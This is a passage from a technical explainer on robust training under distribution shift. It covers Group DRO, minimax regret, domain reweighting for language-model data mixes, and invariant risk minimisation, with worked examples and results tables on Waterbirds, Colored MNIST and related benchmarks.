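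A further adjustment added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant to tune, because small groups overfit more. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The final comparison tuned each method separately and included a simpler alternative, sampling every group equally often. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

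| Dataset | Average-risk training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, and Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. The tuning relied on validation data with group labels. The researchers balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation data, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier if that data were as skewed as the training set. The networks are small by current standards, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the reason for regularising applies to any model that can fit its training data perfectly.

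### The choice of groups

On these datasets, group DRO seems to avoid the limit set by Proposition 2, since it largely stops relying on the shortcut. The way the researchers defined the groups makes this possible.

In the earlier example, 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other, and camels stand on sand equally often. The rule "green means cow" is therefore wrong on 20% of pictures in the first country and 10% in the second. Suppose that a classifier using only the animal's shape is wrong on 25% of pictures in both, perhaps because some labels are wrong. Worst-case training over the two countries selects the background rule, because its highest error is 20% rather than 25%. Colored MNIST, the digit test built for IRM, has training domains of this kind.

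If we now pool the countries and divide the pictures into cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, the background rule is wrong on every cow on sand, so its worst-group error is 100%. If the shape classifier's errors are spread evenly across the groups, its worst-group error is still 25%, so worst-case training selects it.

The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the second set of groups allows more mixtures. An equal mix of the four groups contains as many cows on sand as on grass, so the background does not help predict the label. This mix corresponds to the broken laboratory in the minimax theorem example, where the reading was pure noise. In any mixture of the two countries, the background is still at least 80% reliable, because it is at least that reliable in each.

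Someone has to suspect the shortcut and label it in the training data to create groups of this kind, but the labels can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender labels, using lipstick as a rough substitute and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, to make 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the exact groups and 37.8% for average-risk training.

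### Noisy domains and minimax regret

A domain can have a high risk because the model fits it less well than it could, or because its labels are hard for any model to predict. Worst-case training treats both cases the same.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. The value to predict is always 0.1 in one domain, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. We must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the prediction for both domains, and the loss is the squared error.

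| Prediction | Risk, constant domain | Risk, coin-flip domain | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training gives a prediction of 0.6. This lowers the risk by 0.03 in the coin-flip domain, where even the ideal prediction of 0.5 would have a risk of 0.25, and raises it by 0.21 in the domain where accurate prediction is possible.

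The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each domain's risk. Agarwal and Zhang subtract the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves in that domain. The difference is the *regret*:

$$\text{Regret}^e(f) = R^e(f) - \min_{f'} R^e(f')$$

*Minimax regret* training minimises the highest regret over the domains, and in this example it picks 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, given enough data, their method finds a predictor with small regret in every domain if one exists.

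In the running example, the regret in a laboratory with noise $v$ is $(2+v)\left(b - \tfrac{2}{2+v}\right)^2$. The worst-case predictor has a regret of 0.21 in the precise laboratory and 0 in the noisy one. Minimax regret training makes the two regrets equal, at about 0.07, with $b \approx 0.52$. The resulting predictor relies on the reading slightly more than the average-risk predictor does, and its risk at $v = 20$ is 5.80, higher than that of any predictor in the table above. Using regret corrects for how hard the training domains are, but Proposition 2 still applies, as it does with any baseline.

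The choice of baseline can also affect the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the variance of the label as one option, which turns the objective into maximising the lowest explained variance across domains. Here the label has a variance of 3 in both laboratories, so subtracting it does not change the solution. The laboratories differ in difficulty because of the reading, and the variance of the label does not measure that difference.

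Minimax regret can also lead to a bad choice. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one predictor has a risk of 0.5 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second, while another has risks of just over 0.5 and exactly 0.4. Almost anyone would choose the second predictor, but minimax regret favours the first. This is because a third predictor has zero risk in the first domain (and a risk of 1 in the other), so the small difference between the first two predictors in that domain determines the choice. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen when the best predictor for one domain has low risk because it overfits.

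### Text sources in language models

The training data for a language model come from sources such as web pages, books and code, and someone must decide how much of each to use. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used Group DRO to set these proportions. They trained a small reference model on the default mix, then trained a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO over the sources. For each source, Group DRO used the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeded the reference model's, to account for some sources being harder to predict than others. They then averaged the weights that Group DRO had given each source during the proxy's training, and trained a large model on data sampled in those proportions.

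They tested this on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The table gives log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better:

| Model | Worst source | Average over sources |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, default mix | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 8 billion parameters, DoReMi mix | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion parameters, default mix | 1.94 | 1.87 |
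| 1 billion parameters, DoReMi mix | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| 1 billion parameters, the Group DRO proxy itself | 2.11 | 2.02 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all 22 sources, even though the new mix drastically cut the share of some of them. One collection of medical papers fell from 11% of the mix to 0.5%. Improvement on every source suggests that the default mix was poor, but it does not show that worst-case training makes a better model. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained directly with Group DRO was worse than the ordinary one on every source. Xie and colleagues suspect that rescaling the losses works less well than resampling the data. They also found that the method lost its advantage in downstream accuracy when they dropped the baseline and used the proxy's raw loss.

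Most later papers look for a better signal than the loss. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noise in the losses makes DoReMi's weights swing widely, so DoReMi may need a large part of the training corpus to reach a stable mix. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) gives more weight to the target tasks whose loss is falling most slowly relative to its current level, then favours the data sources that help those tasks. It needs no reference model. They report better results than earlier mixing methods on six reasoning benchmarks.

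Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, show how noise distorts the domain weights in plain Group DRO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and its lead was usually smaller than the noise. A brief spike in the loss on code raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high until the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain, because each update multiplies the previous weights.

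Their corrected method ignores differences within the noise and limits the effect of spikes. It also measures each domain's loss against the lowest level that domain has reached so far, so that extra weight goes to domains that are getting worse and not to those that are always hard. The scores below average the two benchmarks in each domain:

| Weighting rule | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Mean |
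|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| More weight where progress is fastest | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| Plain Group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| Corrected method | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 32.9 |

Plain Group DRO beat the fixed mix in every domain, but a rule with no worst-case element did about as well. The corrected method was best throughout, but most of its advantage seems to come from how it handles noise. When Chen and colleagues removed only the worst-case step, a single run still had a mean of 32.9 and scored 23.3 on code. When they removed the rule that ignores small differences, the mean fell to 32.3 and code to 22.7.

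Giving less weight to domains with a high loss, the opposite of worst-case weighting, can also work. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each domain a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its loss. Li and colleagues argue that high-loss domains also produce noisier gradients. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their rule raised the mean score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and code from 21.4 with unweighted training on the same data to 29.3, and the lowest score from 9.8 to 15.4. They did not compare the rule with Group DRO, but the result shows that a high loss on a text source is a poor sign that the model needs to train harder on it. General text, for example, has a higher loss than worked mathematics because it is less predictable.

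In reinforcement learning, worst-case weighting can instead concentrate training on difficult problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them and applied Group DRO to those groups. The share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with uniform weighting, for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The groups change as the model learns, so this is evidence about efficient training more than about protection from a shift between domains.

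### User groups

Language models are also trained on people's judgements of their answers, and different groups judge differently. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) measured how often a model trained on averaged preferences agreed with each group. The rate was 46.9% overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst-served. Learning a separate reward for each group raised the overall rate to 67.9% and improved the rate for every group, most of all for the two minorities. Much of the conflict between average and worst-group performance therefore came from using one reward for all groups.

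When a single model must serve everyone, its developers must again choose between average and worst-case performance. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) used survey answers from different countries and demographic groups to compare rewarding a model for its average score across groups with rewarding it for its lowest. Averaging underserved the worst-off groups, while using only the lowest score reduced overall agreement. The paper's compromise gives more weight to groups that have scored badly so far but keeps some weight on all of them. It improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most settings it had a higher overall score than the lowest-score rule. The scores measure agreement with another model's predictions of what each group would answer, so their reliability depends on how accurate those predictions are.

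## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can discard the laboratory reading, unlike average-risk and worst-case training, because it considers only predictors that pass a test of invariance.

### The running example under the exact constraint

Take a linear predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ and treat it as a representation with a single feature. A classifier on top of it can only multiply $f$ by some number $w$. If $f$ is invariant, $w = 1$ must be the best multiplier in both laboratories. Under squared error the best multiplier is $\mathbb{E}[fY]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$. In a laboratory with noise $v$ this becomes

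$$(a+b)^2 + (2+v)\,b^2 = a + 3b$$

The average-risk predictor, with $a = b = 0.5$, fails the test. The right-hand side is 2, but the left-hand side is 1.75 when $v = 1$ and 2.25 when $v = 3$. Multiplying its predictions by 1.14 would lower the risk in the precise laboratory, and multiplying them by 0.89 would lower it in the noisy one.

An invariant predictor must satisfy both equations. Subtracting one from the other leaves $2b^2 = 0$, so $b = 0$. The equations then reduce to $a^2 = a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only invariant predictors are therefore the one that always predicts zero, with a risk of 3, and $\hat Y = X_1$, with a risk of 2. IRM selects the second, which is the causal predictor, using only two domains and no causal graph.

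This works only because the laboratories differ. If both had $v = 1$, there would be one equation and a curve of solutions, including the average-risk predictor. Randomly splitting one laboratory's data into two "domains" therefore does not help. Problems with more features generally need more domains.

### From the constraint to a penalty

We can't solve the equations by hand for a neural network, and the constrained problem is also awkward to solve by computer because it is *bilevel*. To check whether a representation is allowed, we would have to find the best classifier on top of it in every domain, and repeat this each time training changes the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far the classifier $w$ is from the best one in each domain.

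The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, where $w^e_\Phi$ is the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in domain $e$. To see why it fails, let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier be $(1, 0)$, which uses only the first feature. The number $c$ sets how strongly the representation passes on the reading, so the invariant choice is $c = 0$. In the running example, the best classifier in a laboratory with noise $v$ is

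$$w^e_\Phi = \left(\frac{v}{2+v},\; \frac{2}{(2+v)\,c}\right)$$

A small $c$ shrinks the reading, and the best classifier compensates with a large weight. The squared distance, summed over the two laboratories, is about $0.60\,(1 + 1/c^2)$, which is 1.2 at $c = 1$, 61 at $c = 0.1$ and about 6,000 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ the second feature vanishes, its weight no longer matters, and the distance can drop to 0. Gradient descent would therefore push $c$ away from the invariant solution. Arjovsky and colleagues found the same jump in their own version of the example, and strong regularisation of the least-squares fit did not remove it.

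The trouble comes from dividing by $c$. The best least-squares classifier solves a set of linear equations, the *normal equations*, and solving them requires inverting a matrix. Arjovsky and colleagues skip the inversion and measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

In the example, this equals $4c^2$ in each laboratory, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$. In general, it is zero exactly when $w$ is a best linear classifier for that domain.

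Training could still shrink the penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, dividing the representation by 10 and multiplying the classifier $w$ by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. Fixing $w$ in advance and training only the representation, which can absorb any rescaling, prevents this.

The simplest choice is the number $w = 1$, which makes $\Phi$ the whole predictor. This looks too crude, but for linear predictors with convex, differentiable risks it loses nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of weights $u$ is an invariant predictor, for a linear representation of some size, if and only if

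$$u^\top \nabla R^e(u) = 0 \quad \text{in every domain } e$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes as we scale up all the weights together, so the condition is the multiplier test from the running example.

The same test makes sense for other losses and for neural networks, which gives the practical method, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \sum_e D^e(\Phi)^2, \qquad D^e(\Phi) = \frac{d}{dw}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\,\Big|_{w=1}$$

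Both sums run over the training domains. The gradient in the penalty, $D^e(\Phi)$, is the derivative of a domain's loss with respect to a single number, $w$, at $w = 1$. For squared error it is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. In classification, $w$ multiplies the network's scores before they become probabilities, so the derivative shows whether more or less confident predictions would lower the loss in that domain. The penalty is zero when neither change would lower the loss in any domain.

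A zero derivative guarantees that $w$ is the best classifier only if the risk is convex in $w$. In the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2021) notes that the risk is convex for linear classifiers with squared error or cross-entropy, but generally not for non-linear ones. For non-linear classifiers, a zero gradient may only mark a saddle point, and Arjovsky calls finding a suitable penalty a completely open problem. Even with a linear classifier, a representation that outputs zero for every input has zero penalty because it makes all linear classifiers equally good, although a different constant might predict better. IRMv1 relies on the risk term to reject this representation.

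Training estimates the derivative from small batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too high a value on average, because the noise adds its variance. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches.

### What lambda controls

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between predictive power and invariance. At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is average-risk training. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, its solutions approach those of the constrained problem, at least for linear classifiers. The table gives the best IRMv1 predictor in the running example for several values:

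| $\lambda$ | Weight on exposure | Weight on reading | Mean training risk | Risk at $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| Exact constraint | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Once $\lambda$ is large, halving the weight on the reading takes roughly an eightfold increase in $\lambda$. The weight falls this slowly because the two laboratories' conditions differ by $2b^2$, and squaring this gives a penalty proportional to $b^4$, which is almost flat near zero. No finite $\lambda$ removes the reading completely. A small remaining weight helps at $v = 20$, but in a laboratory with $v = 1{,}000$, the predictor for $\lambda = 1{,}000$ would have a risk of about 5.3, compared with 2 for the causal predictor.

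This may be one reason people use very large penalty weights. In the short sample program that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar regression, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the risk.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* also tested IRMv1 on harder regressions, with ten causal and ten non-causal features and three training domains, one of which was used to choose $\lambda$. In half of the eight set-ups a hidden variable affected both the features and the label, and in half the method received only a scrambled mixture of the features. IRMv1 recovered the most accurate weights in all eight, and in most its error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of average-risk training. It also beat the earlier method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, which was so conservative that it rejected most of the true causes.

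### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and images of the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

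The digit's shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy everywhere. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in training, but only 10% in the test. The results, in per cent, are averages over ten runs, and the last two rows are theoretical values:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Average-risk training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
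| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

Following colour alone would give 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test domain, so the ordinary network relied mostly on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than the ordinary network's in training but about 50 points higher in the test domain. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the greyscale network, which had no access to colour.

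The penalty works against colour for the same reason that the constraint rules out the background in the cow example: the right level of confidence differs between the training domains. Whatever confidence a network that looks only at colour settles on, rescaling its scores would lower the loss in at least one of them. A network that looks only at shape should be 75% sure in both. (Some mixtures of colour and shape can also pass the test, as a two-bit model of the task shows.)

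The trained IRM network was only approximately invariant, because among images with its most extreme scores, the share with label 1 still differed between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few such images to estimate the difference well. They also note that a rival approach, which makes the distribution of features within each label the same in every domain, could in principle solve this task equally well. Unlike IRM, that approach would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

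The comparison in the table is biased towards IRM, however. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the settings for average-risk training were arbitrary, while those for IRM came from trying random settings and keeping the network that did best on data including the test domain. When the paper reran both methods with squared error across the whole range of random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than average-risk training. But picking the IRMv1 network that did best in the training domains would have given one that did notably worse in the test domain than a predictor that ignores its input. IRM therefore has an advantage on this task, although finding a good IRM network took information about the test domain that a user wouldn't normally have.

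### Starting points and penalty schedules

IRMv1 is also hard to train from scratch. An independent replication, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describes two ways it fails on Colored MNIST. If $\lambda$ is too low, the network behaves as in average-risk training, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in testing. If $\lambda$ is too high, the network collapses to the same output for every image and its accuracy stays at 50%. No classifier is better than another on a constant representation, so the penalty is zero and the network never recovers.

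The running example contains the same trap. Its two invariant predictors are $\hat Y = 0$ and $\hat Y = X_1$. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the IRMv1 objective (averaged over the laboratories) is 3 at the first and 2 at the second, but it rises above 7 on every path between them. Gradient descent that starts near zero will therefore not reach $\hat Y = X_1$, and a newly initialised network usually does start with outputs near zero.

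The replication avoided this problem by starting with $\lambda = 0$ and raising it slowly, so that the network first learned to predict something. According to the replication, the original code similarly keeps $\lambda$ at zero for a while, then jumps to its full value. Training was still unstable from run to run, and the replication stopped it when accuracy looked acceptable in all the domains, including the test domain.

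Eastwood and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. They trained each method once from random weights and once from a network that had already had 400 steps of average-risk training. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) made a similar comparison in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. Lopez-Paz and Bottou are two of IRM's inventors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

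| Method | Eastwood and colleagues, random start | Same, pretrained | Zhang and colleagues, random start | Same, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 | not tested | not tested |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 | 54.0 | 68.9 |
| Greyscale network | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

From a random start, IRM did little better than guessing, as we would expect from a network close to collapse. After pretraining, it came within about three percentage points of the greyscale network. Two other methods showed the same pattern in Eastwood and colleagues' test. V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, rose from 55.2% to 71.6%, and a method that minimises quantile risk rose from 53.4% to 71.4%.

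Pretraining barely helped Group DRO because the problem lies in its objective. Worst-case training over these two domains favours a model that relies on colour, whatever its initial weights, just as it favoured one that relied on the background in the cow example.

Both groups chose their settings using data from the test domain, so the pretrained scores show what IRM can reach under favourable tuning. One of those settings, the length of pretraining, strongly affects the results. Zhang and colleagues tried nine methods with up to 250 passes over the data before applying the penalty. Without pretraining, all nine failed at every penalty weight tested. With pretraining, the results varied erratically with the number of passes, and too many could reduce accuracy by more than 20%.

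Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on images without the colour cue, so that it started from the right solution, and then applied six of the methods with the largest penalty weight they had considered. The networks began to rely more on colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraint, or that the constraint may have other solutions that use colour. The first problem occurs in the running example, where training that starts at the causal predictor with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ would move to a weight of 0.06 on the reading.

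A penalty that is too strong to train with can therefore still be too weak to keep the network at the intended solution. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by building a varied set of features before applying IRM. They trained a second network to do well both on the images that a first network got right and on those it got wrong, which pushed the second network to find other features. They then trained one representation to reproduce the outputs of both networks and froze it. With only the top layer left to train, IRM reached 69.9%, while average-risk training reached 35.6%. With the features frozen, IRM doesn't have to learn to detect the digit's shape, only whether to rely on shape or colour.

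A method can also succeed on Colored MNIST by assuming that the stable feature is the second-easiest to learn. Shape happens to be the second-easiest feature in this task, and a method that looks for that feature reached 70.9%. When Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that shape predicted the label better than colour did, that method fell to 51.0%, while IRM on frozen features scored 80.3% and average-risk training 71.7%. This is better evidence for IRM than the original task, because the same objective worked whether shape was a stronger or weaker predictor than colour.

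Later methods almost match a greyscale network on the original Colored MNIST task, so the task is now of little use for deciding which of them is best. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) reports 70.2% for a method that aligns the training domains with each other, against 71.0% for its greyscale network.

### Invariance as a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the bilevel problem in another way. It gives every domain its own classifier and uses the average of these classifiers to make predictions. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, changing each one to lower the average classifier's risk in its domain while holding the others fixed. The classifiers are at a *Nash equilibrium* when changing any one of them alone cannot lower the risk in its domain.

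Ahuja and colleagues prove that the predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. With $m$ domains, the average becomes any chosen classifier $w'$ if one domain's classifier is set to $m w'$ minus the sum of the others. If no such change lowers that domain's risk, the current average is already the best classifier for that domain. At equilibrium this is true of every domain, which is the definition of invariance. The result also covers non-linear classifiers, which IRMv1's penalty does not.

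An equilibrium may not exist for a given representation, though. If the representation in the running example keeps both exposure and reading, the best weight on the reading is 0.67 in the precise laboratory and 0.40 in the noisy one. Each turn undoes the previous one, and the two classifiers move further apart. They settle on the causal predictor only if the representation drops the reading.

Something similar happened in the experiments. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average classifier relied on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly did. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low phase, using a threshold that they set by looking at the accuracy curve. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

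| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 0.7 |
| Worst-case training | 15.2 ± 2.5 | 29.2 ± 8.6 |
| IRMv1 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Game, fixed representation | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 |
| Game, learned representation | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Greyscale network | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

The game was clearly better on clothing and somewhat worse on digits, but its results varied much less between runs on both. The stopping rule probably accounts for part of this, since it stops training when the classifier relies least on colour. The rule also relies on knowing that lower training accuracy is a good sign here, which a user who did not know the spurious feature would have no way to tell.

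## When does invariant risk minimisation miss the invariant predictor?

In the running example, two laboratories were enough for the exact constraint to rule out the reading, but that example has only one spurious feature. With several spurious features, some combination of them may look stable in every training domain.

### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied this problem with a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features follow normal distributions around a mean that changes sign with the label:

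$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The stable features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every domain $e$, while the mean and variance of the spurious features $z_s$ depend on $e$. The learner has unlimited data from each of $m$ training domains. It observes a mixture of the two sets of features, from which it could in principle recover both.

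Suppose the mixture and the representation are linear, and let $d_s$ be the number of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if $m > d_s$, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from useless ones and some degenerate coincidences. IRM then finds the best invariant predictor. If $m \le d_s$ and the domains' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore selects a predictor that uses spurious features.

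The proof uses the fact that if a normally distributed feature has mean $\pm k$ (depending on the label) and variance $s^2$, the best weight on it is $2k/s^2$. A combination of spurious features therefore passes the test if the ratio of its mean to its variance is the same in every domain. This gives one linear equation per domain and one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution exists as long as there are no more domains than spurious features.

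For example, take two spurious features with variance 1, whose means are $(3, 1)$ in one domain and $(1, 2)$ in the other. The first feature plus twice the second has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5 in both domains, so its best weight is 2 in both. This combination alone misclassifies 1.3% of examples, while a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 misclassifies 16%. Using both reduces the error to 0.7% and satisfies IRM's constraint. If the spurious correlations later reverse, the error is 95%. A third training domain with means $(2, -1)$ would rule out this combination, because its mean is zero there. No other combination of the spurious features satisfies the constraint in all three domains.

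Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with six spurious features. The stable features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% until their correlations reversed. With fewer than six training domains, IRM performed about as well as average-risk training and failed just as badly after a reversal. With more than six, it did far better. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that training can miss. They had to tune $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully because training otherwise often collapsed to the average-risk solution.

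Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than there are training domains, though nobody knows how many a set of photographs contains.

### Solutions that are invariant only near the training data

With a non-linear representation, passing the threshold is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They draw a ball around each training domain's mean for each label in the space of spurious features. Inside the balls, the representation keeps only the stable features, so the predictor is the best invariant one. Outside them, the representation keeps all the features, and the classifier uses the weights that average-risk training would choose.

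The IRMv1 penalty for this predictor is tiny because almost no training example falls outside the balls. If the spurious features have variance 1, an example typically lies about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from its mean. For balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, the share of examples outside is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\min\left(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon-1)^2\right)\right)$$

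With 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the typical distance is 32, the radius is 39 and $p$ is about 3 in 100 trillion. The bound on the penalty is proportional to $p^2$, so it would take an enormous number of training examples to tell this predictor from the invariant one.

When a new domain's mean is far from every training mean, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor matches average-risk training on all but a small share $q$ of them. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough to put the average score at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the predictor's error exceeds $0.975 - q$. This part of the theorem also assumes that the average-risk weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training domain.

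The theorem shows that such predictors exist, so a low risk and a low penalty cannot guarantee invariance far from the training data. It does not show that training finds them. A real network has practically no training examples outside the balls, so its behaviour there depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds. The problem would disappear if the training domains covered the whole range of future domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues would then expect average-risk or worst-case training to do as well as IRM. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes IRM in large networks as one bias among many and treats the choice of domains as the main question.

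### What the linear version lets through

IRMv1 can also miss the invariant predictor on a very simple task with unlimited data. The exact constraint compares the average label across domains separately for each value of the representation. IRMv1, with its linear classifier, checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss, so more predictors pass.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows the consequences in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$ represents the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. $X_2$ represents its colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$. The two training domains have $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ equal to $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$. The test domain has $(0.1, 0.9)$, so $X_2$ differs from the label 90% of the time.

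Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ be the correlations of shape and colour with the label. For a predictor $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and squared error, the test $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ becomes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1w_2 = aw_1 + b_e w_2$$

Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves $2aw_1w_2 = w_2$. In the running example, this step forced the weight on the spurious feature to be zero. Here there is a second possibility, $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, which gives $w_2 = \pm 0.33$. The solution with $w_2 = 0.33$ has a lower training loss than the one that uses shape alone, so the linear version of IRM selects it. The losses below are half the mean squared error:

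| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average-risk training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper gives 0.28 for the test loss of average-risk training, but its predictor has that loss at $(0.1, 0.8)$. At $(0.1, 0.9)$ the loss is 0.30.)

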